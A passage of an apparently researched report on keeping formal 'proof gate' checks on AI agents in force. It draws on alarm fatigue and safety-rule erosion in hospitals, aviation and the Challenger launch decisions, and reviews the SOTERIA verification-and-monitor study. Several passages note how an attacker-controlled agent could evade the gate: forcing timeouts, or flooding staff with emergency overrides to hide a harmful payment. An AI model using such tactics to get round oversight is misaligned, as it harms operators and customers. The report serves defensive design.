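The new system's list of severe combinations was longer and probably included some less dangerous ones, but that explains only part of the fall. Five of the combinations that most often triggered a hard stop in the old system were also in the top tier of the new one. Clinicians gave up one of the drugs in all 172 cases in the last six months of the old system, but in only 28 of 173 cases in the first six months of the new one.

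In March 2016 the hospital hid the minor warnings, which halved the number that interrupted clinicians. As the bottom rows of the table show, acceptance of severe warnings rose by less than 4 percentage points, and clinicians still overrode about seven in eight of them. Wright and colleagues suggest that clinicians may already have lost trust in the warnings, and that reducing their number was not enough to restore it.

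They think other changes mattered more, above all the loss of clear differences between tiers. The old system warned clinicians as soon as they chose a drug, while the new one warned them only when they had finished the order and were ready to sign. The new system could show many warnings at once, and clinicians could dismiss them all with one click. The hospital could have required a reason for each override, as the old system did, but chose not to.

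Wright and colleagues cite the earlier comparison as showing what happened when one system added tiers. It compared two hospitals, so it supports their conclusion less strongly than they suggest. Neither study measured harm to patients, but both found effects in the same direction, and the fall at the Brigham is too large to dismiss.

There is little evidence from elsewhere on reducing alarms. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a recent review, reports that three methods have proved feasible in single-site studies: tiered warnings, required reasons for overriding them, and software that learns which warnings a doctor tends to ignore. Such software has the same flaw as a coding agent that learns permissions from a tired user's clicks.

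### Warnings that people heeded

Browser warnings show that people do not inevitably ignore messages they see often. Browsers interrupt users when a site may install harmful software, may be a fake that steals passwords (phishing), or has an identity the browser cannot verify. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt measured responses to more than 25 million of these warnings in Chrome and Firefox for *Alice in Warningland* (2013).

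| Warning | Firefox users who continued | Chrome users who continued |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful software | 7% | 23% |
| Phishing | 9% | 18% |
| Site's identity not verified | 33% | 70% |

Most people heeded the warnings about harmful software and phishing, which were usually right. Many more ignored the identity warning, which often appeared because a harmless site was badly set up by its owner. The reasoned explanation predicts this pattern. People treated the kinds of warning differently, so the unreliable one did not make them ignore the rest.

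Accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, because the identity warning was much more effective in Firefox than in Chrome. Firefox required more steps to continue, and it remembered users' decisions by default, so they saw fewer repeat warnings. The two browsers also had different users, some of whom may have known that a site was safe. But Akhawe and Felt observed people on their own computers with their own passwords at risk, which makes their results more convincing than those of a laboratory study.

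### 275 alarms in 11 minutes

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. The operators spent about five hours trying to bring the plant under control. A valve was stuck shut, but the control system showed it as open. Flammable liquid built up until a pipe failed, and the escaping vapour exploded. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries.

The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, reported that two operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. The plant had too many alarms and did too little to distinguish important ones from unimportant ones. The operators had other problems, including displays that gave no overview of the process, so fewer alarms alone might not have prevented the explosion.

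The operators were overloaded, and no amount of training would have let them keep up if they took every alarm seriously. The alarms also came fastest when the operators most needed time to think, because one fault in a plant sets off many alarms. Similarly, one change could cause many failures at a proof gate. If a payment service changes its fees overnight and the world model no longer matches, hundreds of agents may be unable to prove anything about their payments the next morning.

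A 1999 guide to alarm systems from EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, recommends a long-term average of no more than one alarm per operator every ten minutes, and no more than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The operators at Milford Haven received alarms at about 25 times the limit for a major upset. Later American and international standards adopted similar limits. Under the guide, every alarm should also have a defined response, so a condition that requires no action should not trigger an alarm.

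A limit per person is useful because it is based on how many alarms people can handle rather than how many engineers would like to send. But a plant manager can meet the limit by deleting alarms that matter, just as a company can improve its gate's statistics by deleting a clause. An acceptable average may also hide a flood of alarms during an upset, so the guide sets a separate limit for upsets.

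### When nobody can ignore the warning

Hard stops remove the option to ignore a warning. In a randomised trial, researchers at two Philadelphia hospitals tested a nearly hard stop on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic. A doctor who still wanted both usually had to call the pharmacy. Penn Medicine reports that 57.2 percent of these warnings had the desired effect, compared with 13.5 percent in the control group, where pharmacists intervened as usual.

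After six months, the university's review board ended the trial because four patients had received their treatment late. The two groups had produced only 342 warnings in total, so there was at least one delayed patient for every 85 warnings. The board had good reason to act, and nothing suggests that it acted for convenience. But although it knew which patients had waited, nobody could identify those whom the hard stop had saved from a serious bleed.

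The hard stops at Partners lasted much longer. Its clinics were already using them in February 2004, and the Brigham's clinics kept them until changing systems in 2015. They may have lasted because they were rare. In one year of Paterno's data, 1,510 clinicians received 16,603 warnings, of which only 73 were hard stops, an average of about one per clinician every 20 years. Partners considered hard stops controversial and used them sparingly. It let clinicians override the warning about warfarin and the antibiotic, and they accepted 45 percent of those about the double-strength tablets. That is not far below the 57 percent in Philadelphia, although the settings and measures differed.

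These two cases suggest that people will tolerate an absolute refusal for many years if it is rare and nearly always right. At the 3 percent false refusal rate used earlier, a proof gate would refuse far more often than that. The Brigham lost its hard stops because it moved to software that did not support them, not because of fatigue. A company could lose its proof gate the same way when it moves its agents to another platform.

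Downgrading a refusal to a warning gives up much of its effect. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital where mandatory alerts stopped 96.9 percent of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2 percent and reminders stopped 1 percent. The levels covered different problems, so the alert level does not explain the whole difference. But the hospital had moved some categories down to reminders, and doctors then issued most of those prescriptions anyway. An operator whose proof gate only warns about some actions should expect a similar result if people or agents can continue past the warning.

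Alarm fatigue at a proof gate would affect the staff who handle stuck actions and can override the gate or change its settings. Alarms have already had similar effects in hospitals. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a recent review, found mostly negative effects of alerts in 30 of 48 studies. In some cases, hospitals disabled alarms because nurses had previously been unable to cope with them.

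The refinery limits give a rough idea of how many refusals such staff could handle. In the earlier example, 48 to 207 false refusals per 10,000 gated calls reached a person. If a company's agents made 10,000 such calls a day, its staff would receive a false refusal every 7 to 30 minutes around the clock. The higher rate exceeds the refinery limit for one operator, and each refusal takes about ten minutes to resolve.

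A proof gate could sort its refusals better than most alarm systems sort their alarms. It could separate refusals where the solver found an outcome that breaks a clause from those where the solver only ran out of time. Suppose 20 of the 310 refusals in the earlier example are of the first kind, and those 20 include 8 of the 10 unsafe actions. Staff would then find a real danger in 40 percent of that group and in fewer than 1 percent of the other 290.

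These numbers are invented, and a cautious world model would produce some outcomes that could never happen. But the staff would have a small group of refusals worth reading carefully, which the nurses in San Francisco did not have. They would also have a strong reason to approve the other 290 without reading them, including the two unsafe ones. An attacker who controls an agent could exploit this by making the agent's requests time out.

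## How did exceptions weaken safety rules in spaceflight, aviation and hospital records?

When staff approve a stuck action by hand, they make an exception to a rule, and each harmless exception makes the next one easier to justify. This pattern has a long history in organisations with strict written rules. NASA kept flying the Space Shuttle with a joint that did not meet its own requirements. Boeing gave a flight-control function on the 737 MAX a hazard rating that was too low. Hospital staff used a special route into patient records so often that it became routine. In each case, people decided when a safety rule applied, as they would with a proof gate, although nobody had to submit a proof to a machine.

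### The joint in the Shuttle's boosters

The Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were built from stacked steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup to the first. On 28 January 1986, hot gas escaped through one of these joints, and the accident destroyed Challenger and killed its crew of seven. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) traces the decisions about the joint back to its design.

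In 1977 a test showed that pressure inside the booster bent the joint open, although the designers had expected the pressure to close it. The second ring could then lose contact with the metal. Engineers at Marshall, the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, wanted a redesign, but the manufacturer, Thiokol, did not think the problem was serious. In November 1980 NASA rated the joint "Criticality 1R", meaning that its failure could destroy the vehicle but that it had a backup. According to the same document, nobody could verify the backup once the pressure passed about 40 percent of its maximum. Arnold Aldrich, who later managed the Shuttle programme, told investigators that he would have read that text as describing Criticality 1, the rating for parts with no backup.

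After further tests, Marshall accepted that the second ring was not a reliable backup, and in December 1982 it changed the rating to Criticality 1. The joint now broke a rule that nearly every system must be able to fail once without endangering the crew. NASA could redesign the joint or exempt it, and in March 1983, a week before the next launch, it approved a waiver. Two managers said NASA approved the waiver so that the flight could go ahead. Michael Weeks, who signed it, denied this and said the boosters had seemed "one of the least worrisome things" in the programme.

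The stricter rating had little effect because the exemption removed its main consequence. The exemption was also routine, since every Criticality 1 component needed a waiver. Many people did not learn of the new rating. The Rogers Commission found that most problem reports at Marshall and Thiokol still listed the joint as 1R, and that one tracking system still did five weeks after the accident. A manager who relied on those reports would have believed that the joint had a backup.

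### When damage became acceptable

The original design did not allow hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the second Shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas eroded one of them by 0.053 inches, but the main readiness review for the next flight didn't mention it. After a flight in February 1984 caused similar damage, Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches. A laboratory test had shown that a ring could still seal after losing 0.095 inches. NASA accepted further erosion because of that margin of about 5 percent.

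NASA had weakened the specification from "no gas reaches the ring" to "the ring survives the gas", and the new version depended on a calculation that later turned out to be wrong. After a flight in April 1985, engineers found that the first ring in a joint at the booster's nozzle had never sealed. It had lost 0.171 inches, compared with a predicted maximum of 0.070 by then, and the second ring had lost 0.032 inches, compared with a predicted maximum of 0.004.

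Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded in July 1985 with a launch constraint, a formal notice of a problem that stood in the way of flying. Under Marshall's written definition, an open problem blocked launches until engineers had resolved it or had enough evidence to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. But Mulloy told investigators that a constraint required him to show at each readiness review that the latest damage was within past experience and that the earlier analysis still held. That was much easier to show, and each time new damage was accepted, it widened the range of experience used to judge later damage.

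Mulloy had imposed the constraint himself and had the authority to waive it, which he did for six flights in a row. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the managers above it, but the Rogers Commission found that the people responsible for launching Challenger knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers.

The main argument for continuing to fly under the exemption was that a stronger leak test before launch would show whether the first ring could seal. But the test was probably making damage more common. Its higher pressure blew holes in the putty that protected the rings, and hot gas could then reach the rings through those holes. As NASA raised the pressure in two steps, the share of flights with damage or leaks at the nozzle joints rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 percent. Mulloy and a Thiokol engineer both said they had known the test could make holes in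 the putty.

By December 1985 the problem had been open for about six months, and Marshall wanted to clear such old entries from its tracking system. Brian Russell of Thiokol asked to have it closed and listed 17 reasons, although his colleagues were still trying to solve it. When investigators asked why he had made the request, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff marked the problem as closed five days before Challenger's launch. Challenger flew with no waiver on record because the constraint did not come up in the review for that flight. Mulloy said the constraint was missed because of the closure, which he called a mistake.

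The schedule gave NASA a strong reason to keep flying. According to the Rogers Commission, nine flights in 1985 had already strained the programme, but NASA planned 15 for 1986 and projected 24 a year by 1990. It had also committed to launching customers' satellites. Thiokol's supervisor of structures design wrote that some permanent solutions would take several years, so enforcing a launch constraint could have grounded the Shuttle for a long time.

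### What six safe flights could show

Six successful flights under waivers were weak evidence that the seventh would be safe. If each flight had a 39 percent chance of disaster, six successes in a row would still happen about 5 percent of the time. Six successes can therefore rule out only very high risks. Other evidence suggests the Shuttle's real risk was lower than 39 percent.

The engineers had more informative evidence in the records of earlier launches. On the night before Challenger's launch, managers looked only at the temperatures of flights with damaged O-rings and saw no clear pattern. The Rogers Commission included the flights without damage. It found O-ring damage in the joints between segments on all four flights at 63 °F (17 °C) or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66 °F (19 °C) or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights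 would include all four of the coldest would be about 0.3 percent. That calculation somewhat overstates the evidence, because the dividing line between cold and warm comes from the same data, but the difference is large.

The joint was at about 31 °F (−1 °C) when Challenger took off, 22 °F colder than on any earlier flight. Even if the earlier waivers had been reasonable, they would have done little to justify a launch in that cold. The same problem could arise when a company exempts one customer's payments from a proof gate. A clean record of payments to that customer's usual bank account is poor evidence about the first payment to a new account, but the exemption would cover both.

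### Did NASA knowingly gamble?

The Rogers Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol accepted increasing risk apparently because they had "got away with it last time". Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared their decisions to Russian roulette. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, the inquiry judged that the managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were dangerous.

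The sociologist Diane Vaughan gives another explanation in her chapter of NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006). She argues that people at NASA analysed the first case of damage, decided it was acceptable and used that decision as a precedent for the next, without seeing themselves as gambling. She calls this gradual process the normalisation of deviance.

In Vaughan's account, the warnings were easy to misread at the time. A flight with damage might be followed by one with none, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Some incidents happened in such unusual conditions that nobody expected a repeat. Eventually the damage became so common that it seemed to show the booster was working as predicted. Pressure to launch on time made it harder to stop for a doubtful problem, and senior managers depended on the same engineers for information about it. Following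 NASA's procedures also convinced staff that they had done everything possible to keep the flight safe.

Vaughan points out that NASA stopped flights to repair problems it considered a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. This is evidence against the simplest gambling explanation, that managers would have launched regardless of danger. They may still have taken chances only when the danger was uncertain.

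The documents support much of Vaughan's account. Engineers tested the O-rings and calculated safety margins, and Marshall made the risk rating stricter. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned in July 1985 that the company could lose a flight and its crew, yet he later said that he had been comfortable flying in conditions that the data covered. But Marshall did not follow every rule, since it failed to report the launch constraint. Vaughan also writes that NASA downgraded erosion in its official risk ratings, but the records in the Rogers report show that the rating rose from 1R to the stricter 1, followed by a waiver.

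Both explanations could be partly true. The Rogers Commission found that NASA's reporting rules were scattered across many documents and that people disagreed about which ones applied. In 1983, NASA had also reduced the reports that Marshall had to send to higher management, partly to streamline its work now that the Shuttle was supposedly in routine operation. A manager could therefore have broken one rule while believing that he had followed the procedure.

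If Vaughan is right, a company that wants to prevent exception creep needs someone to check whether the whole series of exceptions makes sense. Having honest managers explain each exception isn't enough, because careful people could write a convincing explanation every time, each relying on the one before.

The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended against flying below 53 °F (12 °C), the lowest temperature of any earlier flight. Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation during a discussion with NASA. Vaughan writes that the engineers had to prove it was unsafe to fly, although they normally had to prove it was safe. A proof gate keeps the burden of proof on the agent for every action that reaches it. But people decide on exemptions outside the gate, where a manager can easily ask the safety team to show that an exemption would cause harm. The team usually can't show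 this for rare accidents, even if the danger is real.

NASA changed many of its procedures after the disaster. It reviewed every item on its list of critical parts and began to record all anomalies so that staff could follow trends. In 2003 it nevertheless lost the Shuttle Columbia and another seven astronauts after insulating foam hit the wing. Vaughan found a similar process behind that accident, except that NASA had treated foam damage as a maintenance problem from the start, because the designers expected to replace damaged heat-protection tiles after each flight. Few people worried about it, and there was no series of alarmed memos like the one about the O-rings. If a hazard is rated too low at first, it may not need a waiver, and the discussion that a waiver might provoke may never happen.

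### How MCAS kept a low hazard rating

Boeing's 737 MAX had a software function called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down by moving part of the tail. It acted on readings of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings activated MCAS on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

Aviation regulators require stronger protection against failures with worse consequences. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating depended on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reports that Boeing used simulator tests to help justify its hazard assessment. In at least one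 of those sessions, a pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond, according to an internal email from November 2012. Another Boeing pilot had responded faster, but wrote that the question needed more analysis.

Boeing did not tell the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the test pilot's slow response, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020). That response was a good reason to check the assumption that pilots in general would respond quickly, though one test doesn't establish how an average pilot would respond.

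Boeing then gave MCAS more power without changing its rating. The first version worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the tail surface by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds and allowed it to move the surface by up to 2.5 degrees. MCAS also relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. According to the committee's fact sheet, relying on one sensor contradicted an FAA requirement. The Transportation Department's inspector general later reported that key FAA certification engineers had not known about the increase.

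MCAS needed no exemption because its rating already allowed weaker protection. This resembles reclassifying an action as low-stakes, except that the action changed while its label stayed the same. Suppose the payment company from the earlier examples classifies its refund tool as low-stakes because the tool can return at most 50 euros, and a software update then removes that limit. The agent's refunds could now cause serious losses without reaching the proof gate. Even measuring coverage against the original rules would not reveal this, because those rules never classified refunds as high-stakes.

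Boeing wanted the 737 MAX to differ little from older 737s, partly for commercial reasons. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* (2020) describes "Level B" training, which did not require a flight simulator, as a design objective. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training. Regulators might have required that training if they had considered MCAS powerful and dangerous, so Boeing had a financial reason to describe MCAS as a minor addition.

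JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that competition from the Airbus A320neo led Boeing to cut costs and protect its production schedule. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reports that after the crashes, the FAA and the Canadian and European regulators were expected to require simulator training, even for pilots who had flown older 737s. The savings Boeing had promised its customers therefore disappeared.

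Boeing employees also performed some certification tasks on the FAA's behalf. The FAA delegates this work because it can't examine every detail itself and a manufacturer's engineers know its aircraft best. But those engineers depend on the manufacturer for their careers, a problem House investigators called "conflicted representation". A company would create a similar conflict if it let its payments team decide which payments needed proofs. Delegation alone does not explain the MCAS rating, though, because an independent examiner who never learned about the larger tail movement could have made the same mistake.

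The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure says its majority staff prepared the final report, so the report is not a neutral technical investigation, but it is useful evidence about the documents and commercial pressures involved. The original rating may have been too low before Boeing enlarged the function, so the case is a better example of how a classification can go wrong than of how a good rule erodes.

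### Emergency access to patient records

Hospitals restrict who may read a patient's record, but these restrictions can be dangerous when a patient arrives unconscious at a department that has never treated them. Røstad's thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* explains that care is too unpredictable for strict rules, so clinicians need a way to bypass them in emergencies. Hospitals therefore often let staff open records that the normal rules would block, and log the access so that someone can check for misuse later. Specialists sometimes call this "breaking the glass".

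Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital that relied heavily on a mechanism for making exceptions to its access rules. They concluded that staff used it too often and too widely for its use to count as exceptional. The normal rules assigned access by role, but a nurse's or doctor's work can change from day to day. A nurse who helps out on another ward needs that ward's records, even if the system still assigns her to her usual one.

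The main pressure here was to treat patients without delay, not to save money. The hospital had not loosened its written rule, but staff could make exceptions without a manager's approval, and they probably had a good reason for most of them.

Routine use of the special route makes misuse harder to find, even if the number of improper look-ups stays the same. In an invented example, staff use the route for 10 improper look-ups a day. One auditor, who recognises every improper look-up, spends five minutes on each logged use and can therefore check 96 in an eight-hour day.

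| Uses of the special route per day | Share that is improper | Time needed to check all | Improper look-ups the auditor finds per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 8 hours | About 10 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 83 hours | About 1 |
| 5,000 | 0.2% | 417 hours | About 1 every 5 days |

The auditor finds nearly all the misuse when exceptions are rare, but almost none when staff use the special route 5,000 times a day. A large hospital can't feasibly audit every entry, and checking even a few percent is a lot of work. Software could flag suspicious entries, such as a nurse opening a neighbour's record, but it would have to distinguish them from thousands of legitimate exceptions that may look similar.

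A hospital can reduce exceptions without refusing more requests by making its normal rules fit the work better. Since 2001, Norway has required its hospitals to base access to records on decisions about a patient's care. A referral, for example, can give the new department access. This turns some exceptions into permitted uses, but it can also give too many people access if the hospital defines those decisions too broadly.

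An override at a proof gate could become routine in the same way, because most of the refusals staff handle would probably be mistaken. A company may plan to investigate every override, as a hospital might, and then find that there are too many. The danger would be greater if agents could declare emergencies themselves, because an agent under an attacker's control could declare thousands of them and hide one harmful payment among them.

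### Why accident reports can mislead

Investigators examined NASA and Boeing in detail because people died. Organisations that avoided disaster rarely receive the same attention, so we can't use these cases, or Rasmussen's examples, to estimate how often safety rules erode or how often exceptions lead to disaster.

Suppose 1,000 organisations have 10 accidents between them, and investigators find many exceptions in 9 of the 10. If 900 of the organisations grant many exceptions, the accident rate is 1 percent with or without them, so exceptions make no difference. If only 500 do, the rate is 1.8 percent among those organisations and 0.2 percent among the others, a ninefold difference. A reader with only the accident reports would see nine cases out of ten in both situations.

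All the Shuttle's other Criticality 1 parts had waivers too, and most never caused an accident, so a waiver was a poor warning sign. Vaughan notes that the Rogers inquiry found so many items on the critical list that each one seemed less serious. The joint stood out because its damage kept recurring and exceeded predictions, and because the people responsible for launching did not know about the constraint.

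Røstad and Edsberg's study has a different selection problem. They chose a hospital that used exceptions extensively, so their finding can't show what is typical. But the finding does not depend on an accident having happened, because they examined ordinary logs.

Examples of exceptions that stayed rare are harder to find, partly because people have little reason to investigate them. The hard stops in the Partners clinics were a strict rule that lasted. NASA could also enforce a limit when it regarded the danger as clear, as it did when it grounded the Shuttle over the cracked fuel duct. Neither example closely resembles a system that grants exemptions every week, and two are too few to establish a general pattern.

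### What a software gate would have in common

A proof gate would share several features with these failures. Someone has to classify actions before anyone knows everything the tools will be able to do. The people who want an action to go ahead may also control its classification or exemption. Delay affects them immediately, while a harmful exemption may cause no trouble for years. The evidence that an exemption is safe comes mainly from times when nothing went wrong.

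Software makes exception creep easier in one respect. Mulloy had to waive the launch constraint again for each flight, so he had six occasions to reconsider. An administrator can exempt a customer from a proof gate once, and the exemption applies to every later payment unless it expires. If the company makes 1,000 such payments a month, 6,000 may go through in half a year without anyone reconsidering the exemption.

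Agents also act much more often than the Shuttle flew, so a company can find common problems sooner. If an exemption causes harm in 1 percent of payments, and the payments are independent, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one of the first 100 will be harmful. Frequent use helps much less with rare disasters, which may not happen for years.

A gate can also keep better records than NASA did. It can attach the current classification to every action, list all active exemptions and count the payments that use each one. This would prevent confusion like NASA's, where the joint was listed as 1 in some documents and still as 1R in others. The company would still have to send the list to somebody with the authority to act on it. Marshall sent a monthly list of open problems to many recipients in 1984 and 1985, but not to the managers at the next level up. The Rogers Commission found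 that the only copy sent to those managers' space centre went to an engineer in the flight control division.

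## Which measures keep a proof requirement in force?

An operator can make a proof requirement last longer by making proofs easier to produce, so that fewer people ask for exemptions, or by making exemptions harder to get and keep. Researchers have tested a few ways to reduce the burden on AI agents. The evidence for stricter control of exemptions comes mostly from payments, aviation and airport security.

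### Proving common facts once

Contracts that involve payments tend to need the same facts about the payment tool. Ciliberto and colleagues propose packaging such facts in capability modules. A module contains tools, a formal model of what they can do and proofs about them, together with the conditions under which the proofs hold. Suppose a developer proves once that a booking with a cap of *m* euros never adds more than *m* to a family's spending, including fees. If the agent has already committed *b* euros, it can then satisfy the budget clause by proving that

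*b* + *m* ≤ 2,000

Another family with a budget of 5,000 euros can use the same module, and only the number on the right changes.

The module also has to describe what can happen while the agent isn't using it. For example, a merchant may charge for an earlier purchase while the agent is booking a hotel. If the payment model leaves this out, the family could exceed its budget during a call that seems unrelated to payments. Developers who combine modules have to check that each model still covers everything that can happen while the other tools run.

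Modules could also make upkeep easier. If a payment provider changes who may use its credentials, maintainers could look up which contracts rely on the old arrangement instead of reviewing all of them. But a mistake in a popular module would weaken every contract that uses it. Ciliberto and colleagues have not measured how much work reusing modules would save.

### Verifying a plan before the agent acts

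An agent can also prove a whole plan safe before starting, instead of proving each action separately. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on simulated customer service and office tasks.

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation. A language model first writes a plan with branches, such as "look up the reservation, cancel it if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, and otherwise refuse". The verification tool Dafny then checks that the plan never gives a tool invalid inputs, never gets stuck and follows every formal rule. One rule requires the agent to confirm that the customer hasn't already flown part of the trip. The plan above skips this check, so Dafny rejects it before the agent carries out any step. The model uses the error to write a new plan, with up to eight retries.

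While the agent carries out the plan, a monitor checks each tool call against the same rules and blocks any call that would break one. When a call is blocked, the agent can use the plan to see what it can do instead. The monitor only has to evaluate the rules on the calls made so far, so it doesn't search for proofs.

He and colleagues ran 207 tasks with each of four models: GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They compared Soteria with an unguarded agent and three existing safeguards. The table shows averages across the four models. "Best alternative" means whichever of the other four setups completed the most tasks without breaking a rule.

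| Tasks | Unguarded agent, including tasks where it broke a rule | Best alternative, no rule broken | Soteria, no rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 55.5% | 43.0% | 70.0% |
| Online shop (114) | 39.3% | 34.2% | 56.8% |
| Files and documents (43) | 18.0% | 5.2% | 14.0% |

Soteria's average success rate was 1.7 times that of the best alternatives. Its agents broke no rules in any task, while the other setups avoided violations in at most 93 percent of tasks. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the monitor enforced the same 98 rules that He and colleagues used to count violations. They also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results.

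On the airline and shop tasks, agents with Soteria completed more tasks than unguarded agents did, even if tasks completed by breaking a rule count as successes. An operator who switched Soteria off would lose completed tasks as well as safety. But on the longer file and document tasks, a manager who counted only completed tasks would see a loss from using Soteria, because Claude Opus 4.6 completed 13 of the 43 tasks without a safeguard and 8 with Soteria.

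Part of the gain probably comes from having a plan at all. In the online shop, the unguarded Opus agent often gathered all the information it needed and then handed the customer to a human. It made the required change, such as exchanging an item, in only 57 percent of the tasks that needed one. An unverified plan that specified when to act might also have raised that rate.

Another experiment added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks. Verifying the plans raised the share of tasks completed without a violation by 2 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini and not at all for Gemini. Adding the monitor last raised it by 10 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 24 for Gemini. He and colleagues did not report how the monitor performs with an unverified plan, so the contribution of the proofs is unclear.

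The airline test was also repeated five times with GPT-5.4-mini and three planning retries instead of eight. Soteria completed 50.8 percent of tasks without a violation, compared with 48.0 percent for AgentSpec, which monitors tool calls but doesn't make plans. That difference could be due to chance, although AgentSpec's agents still broke rules in about 9 percent of tasks.

On the airline and shop tasks, Soteria cost 1.7 to 6.7 times as much as an unguarded agent because it made a new plan each time the customer replied. The median planning time was 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per reply, depending on the model, and 99 percent of plans took less than 8 seconds. On the file and document tasks, which needed only one plan each, Soteria cost 27 to 83 percent less than the unguarded agent, partly because its agents wasted fewer steps.

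The experiments also support the idea behind capability modules. Soteria builds plans from smaller ones that Dafny has already verified, such as a standard procedure for refunds. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed verification when the model could reuse these parts, compared with 38 of 60 when it had to write everything itself. The parts are procedures rather than facts about tools, but reusing them reduces the work in a similar way.

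### When the plan is only partly verified

If no plan passes within the allowed retries, Soteria uses the best partly verified one and warns the agent about the rules Dafny couldn't confirm. Whether this loosens the proof requirement depends on what the operator has promised.

The monitor still enforces most of a requirement that no tool call break a rule, so an agent under an attacker's control would gain little by deliberately writing plans that fail verification. The fallback is therefore much safer than a gate that lets actions run unchecked after a timeout. But if the requirement is that the agent prove its plan safe before it acts, the fallback is an exception, and 3 of the 68 plans above would have needed it.

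The operator also loses the ability to prevent some problems. One rule for file tasks requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. The monitor can detect a missing check only at the end of the task, because until then the agent could still read the file. That may not matter for a file, but if a rule required every refund to have an entry in the accounts, the monitor would detect a missing entry only after the money had gone.

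Soteria has a strict mode that runs only fully verified plans and allows only the steps in them. This mode would block some harmless actions, such as looking up a second reservation that the customer has just mentioned. An operator could reserve it for high-stakes actions. The published results come from the more flexible mode, so it isn't clear how many more tasks would fail in strict mode.

An operator who keeps the fallback should count partly verified plans separately. If their share rises from 4 percent to 40 percent, the requirement has become much weaker, even though nobody has changed a setting.

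### Blocking when no proof arrives

A proof requirement stays in force only if the gate blocks an action when the proof search times out or the checker fails. A slow prover then interrupts people's work, which gives the company a reason to fix it. If the gate lets actions through instead, the fault can go unnoticed for months. OpenAI's Control Room already blocks by default, but it blocks whole research jobs and doesn't use proofs.

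Blocking an action is easier to accept if the task can be stopped safely. In Ciliberto and colleagues' travel contract, the Airlock can end the task and return the agency's 300 euro fee to the family before the deadline, without waiting for a proof from the agent. A company can't simply cancel salary payments, so it needs staff who can make urgent payments by hand. It also needs to limit what they can pay, because an agent could otherwise cause timeouts on purpose to have its payments made by hand.

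### Exemptions that expire

An exemption with an expiry date ends unless somebody decides to renew it.

Aviation has long used this approach. An airline may fly an aircraft with some equipment out of order if the aircraft's minimum equipment list permits it. The list also sets a deadline for the repair, which may be three, ten or 120 days, depending on the item. If the deadline passes without a repair or an extension, the aircraft has to stay on the ground, so the airline can't keep flying with the defect indefinitely just because it forgot about it.

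Expiry dates on exemptions could help keep a proof gate in force, but not in every case. Suppose a company grants four exemptions a month, and each expires after three months unless its owner renews it.

| Arrangement | Active exemptions after two years |
|---|---|
| No expiry date | 96 |
| Owners renew 95% | 81 |
| Owners renew 50% | 24 |

If owners renew almost every exemption, expiry dates add paperwork and achieve little, as with the six successive waivers for the Shuttle's booster joint. To avoid this, the company could require the owner to state what work would make the exemption unnecessary, such as correcting the model of a supplier's fees. If the owner hasn't done that work, someone else would have to approve any renewal.

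The comparison with aircraft also has a limit. An airline usually knows how to repair a broken part. But a company may have granted an exemption because nobody knows how to model a tool accurately, and a deadline alone doesn't solve that problem.

### Exemptions that depend on results

Under European payment law, payment providers can lose an exemption from strong authentication if their fraud rate rises too high. They normally have to confirm a customer's identity this way, for example with a password plus a code sent to the customer's phone. The consolidated rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's online collection of laws, let a provider skip this check for a remote payment it considers low-risk if three conditions are met. The provider's fraud rate for that type of payment must be no higher than a reference rate, the payment must be below a set amount, and an automatic analysis must find no warning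 signs, such as unusual spending or malware.

The provider calculates the fraud rate over the last 90 days:

fraud rate = value of fraudulent remote payments / value of all remote payments of that type

Fraud counts even if the provider recovers the money. If the fraud rate rises above the reference rate, the provider must tell its regulator immediately and explain how it will bring the rate down. After two consecutive quarters above the reference rate, the provider must stop using the exemption for payments in that range. It can use the exemption again after one quarter at or below the reference rate, once it has sent the regulator evidence.

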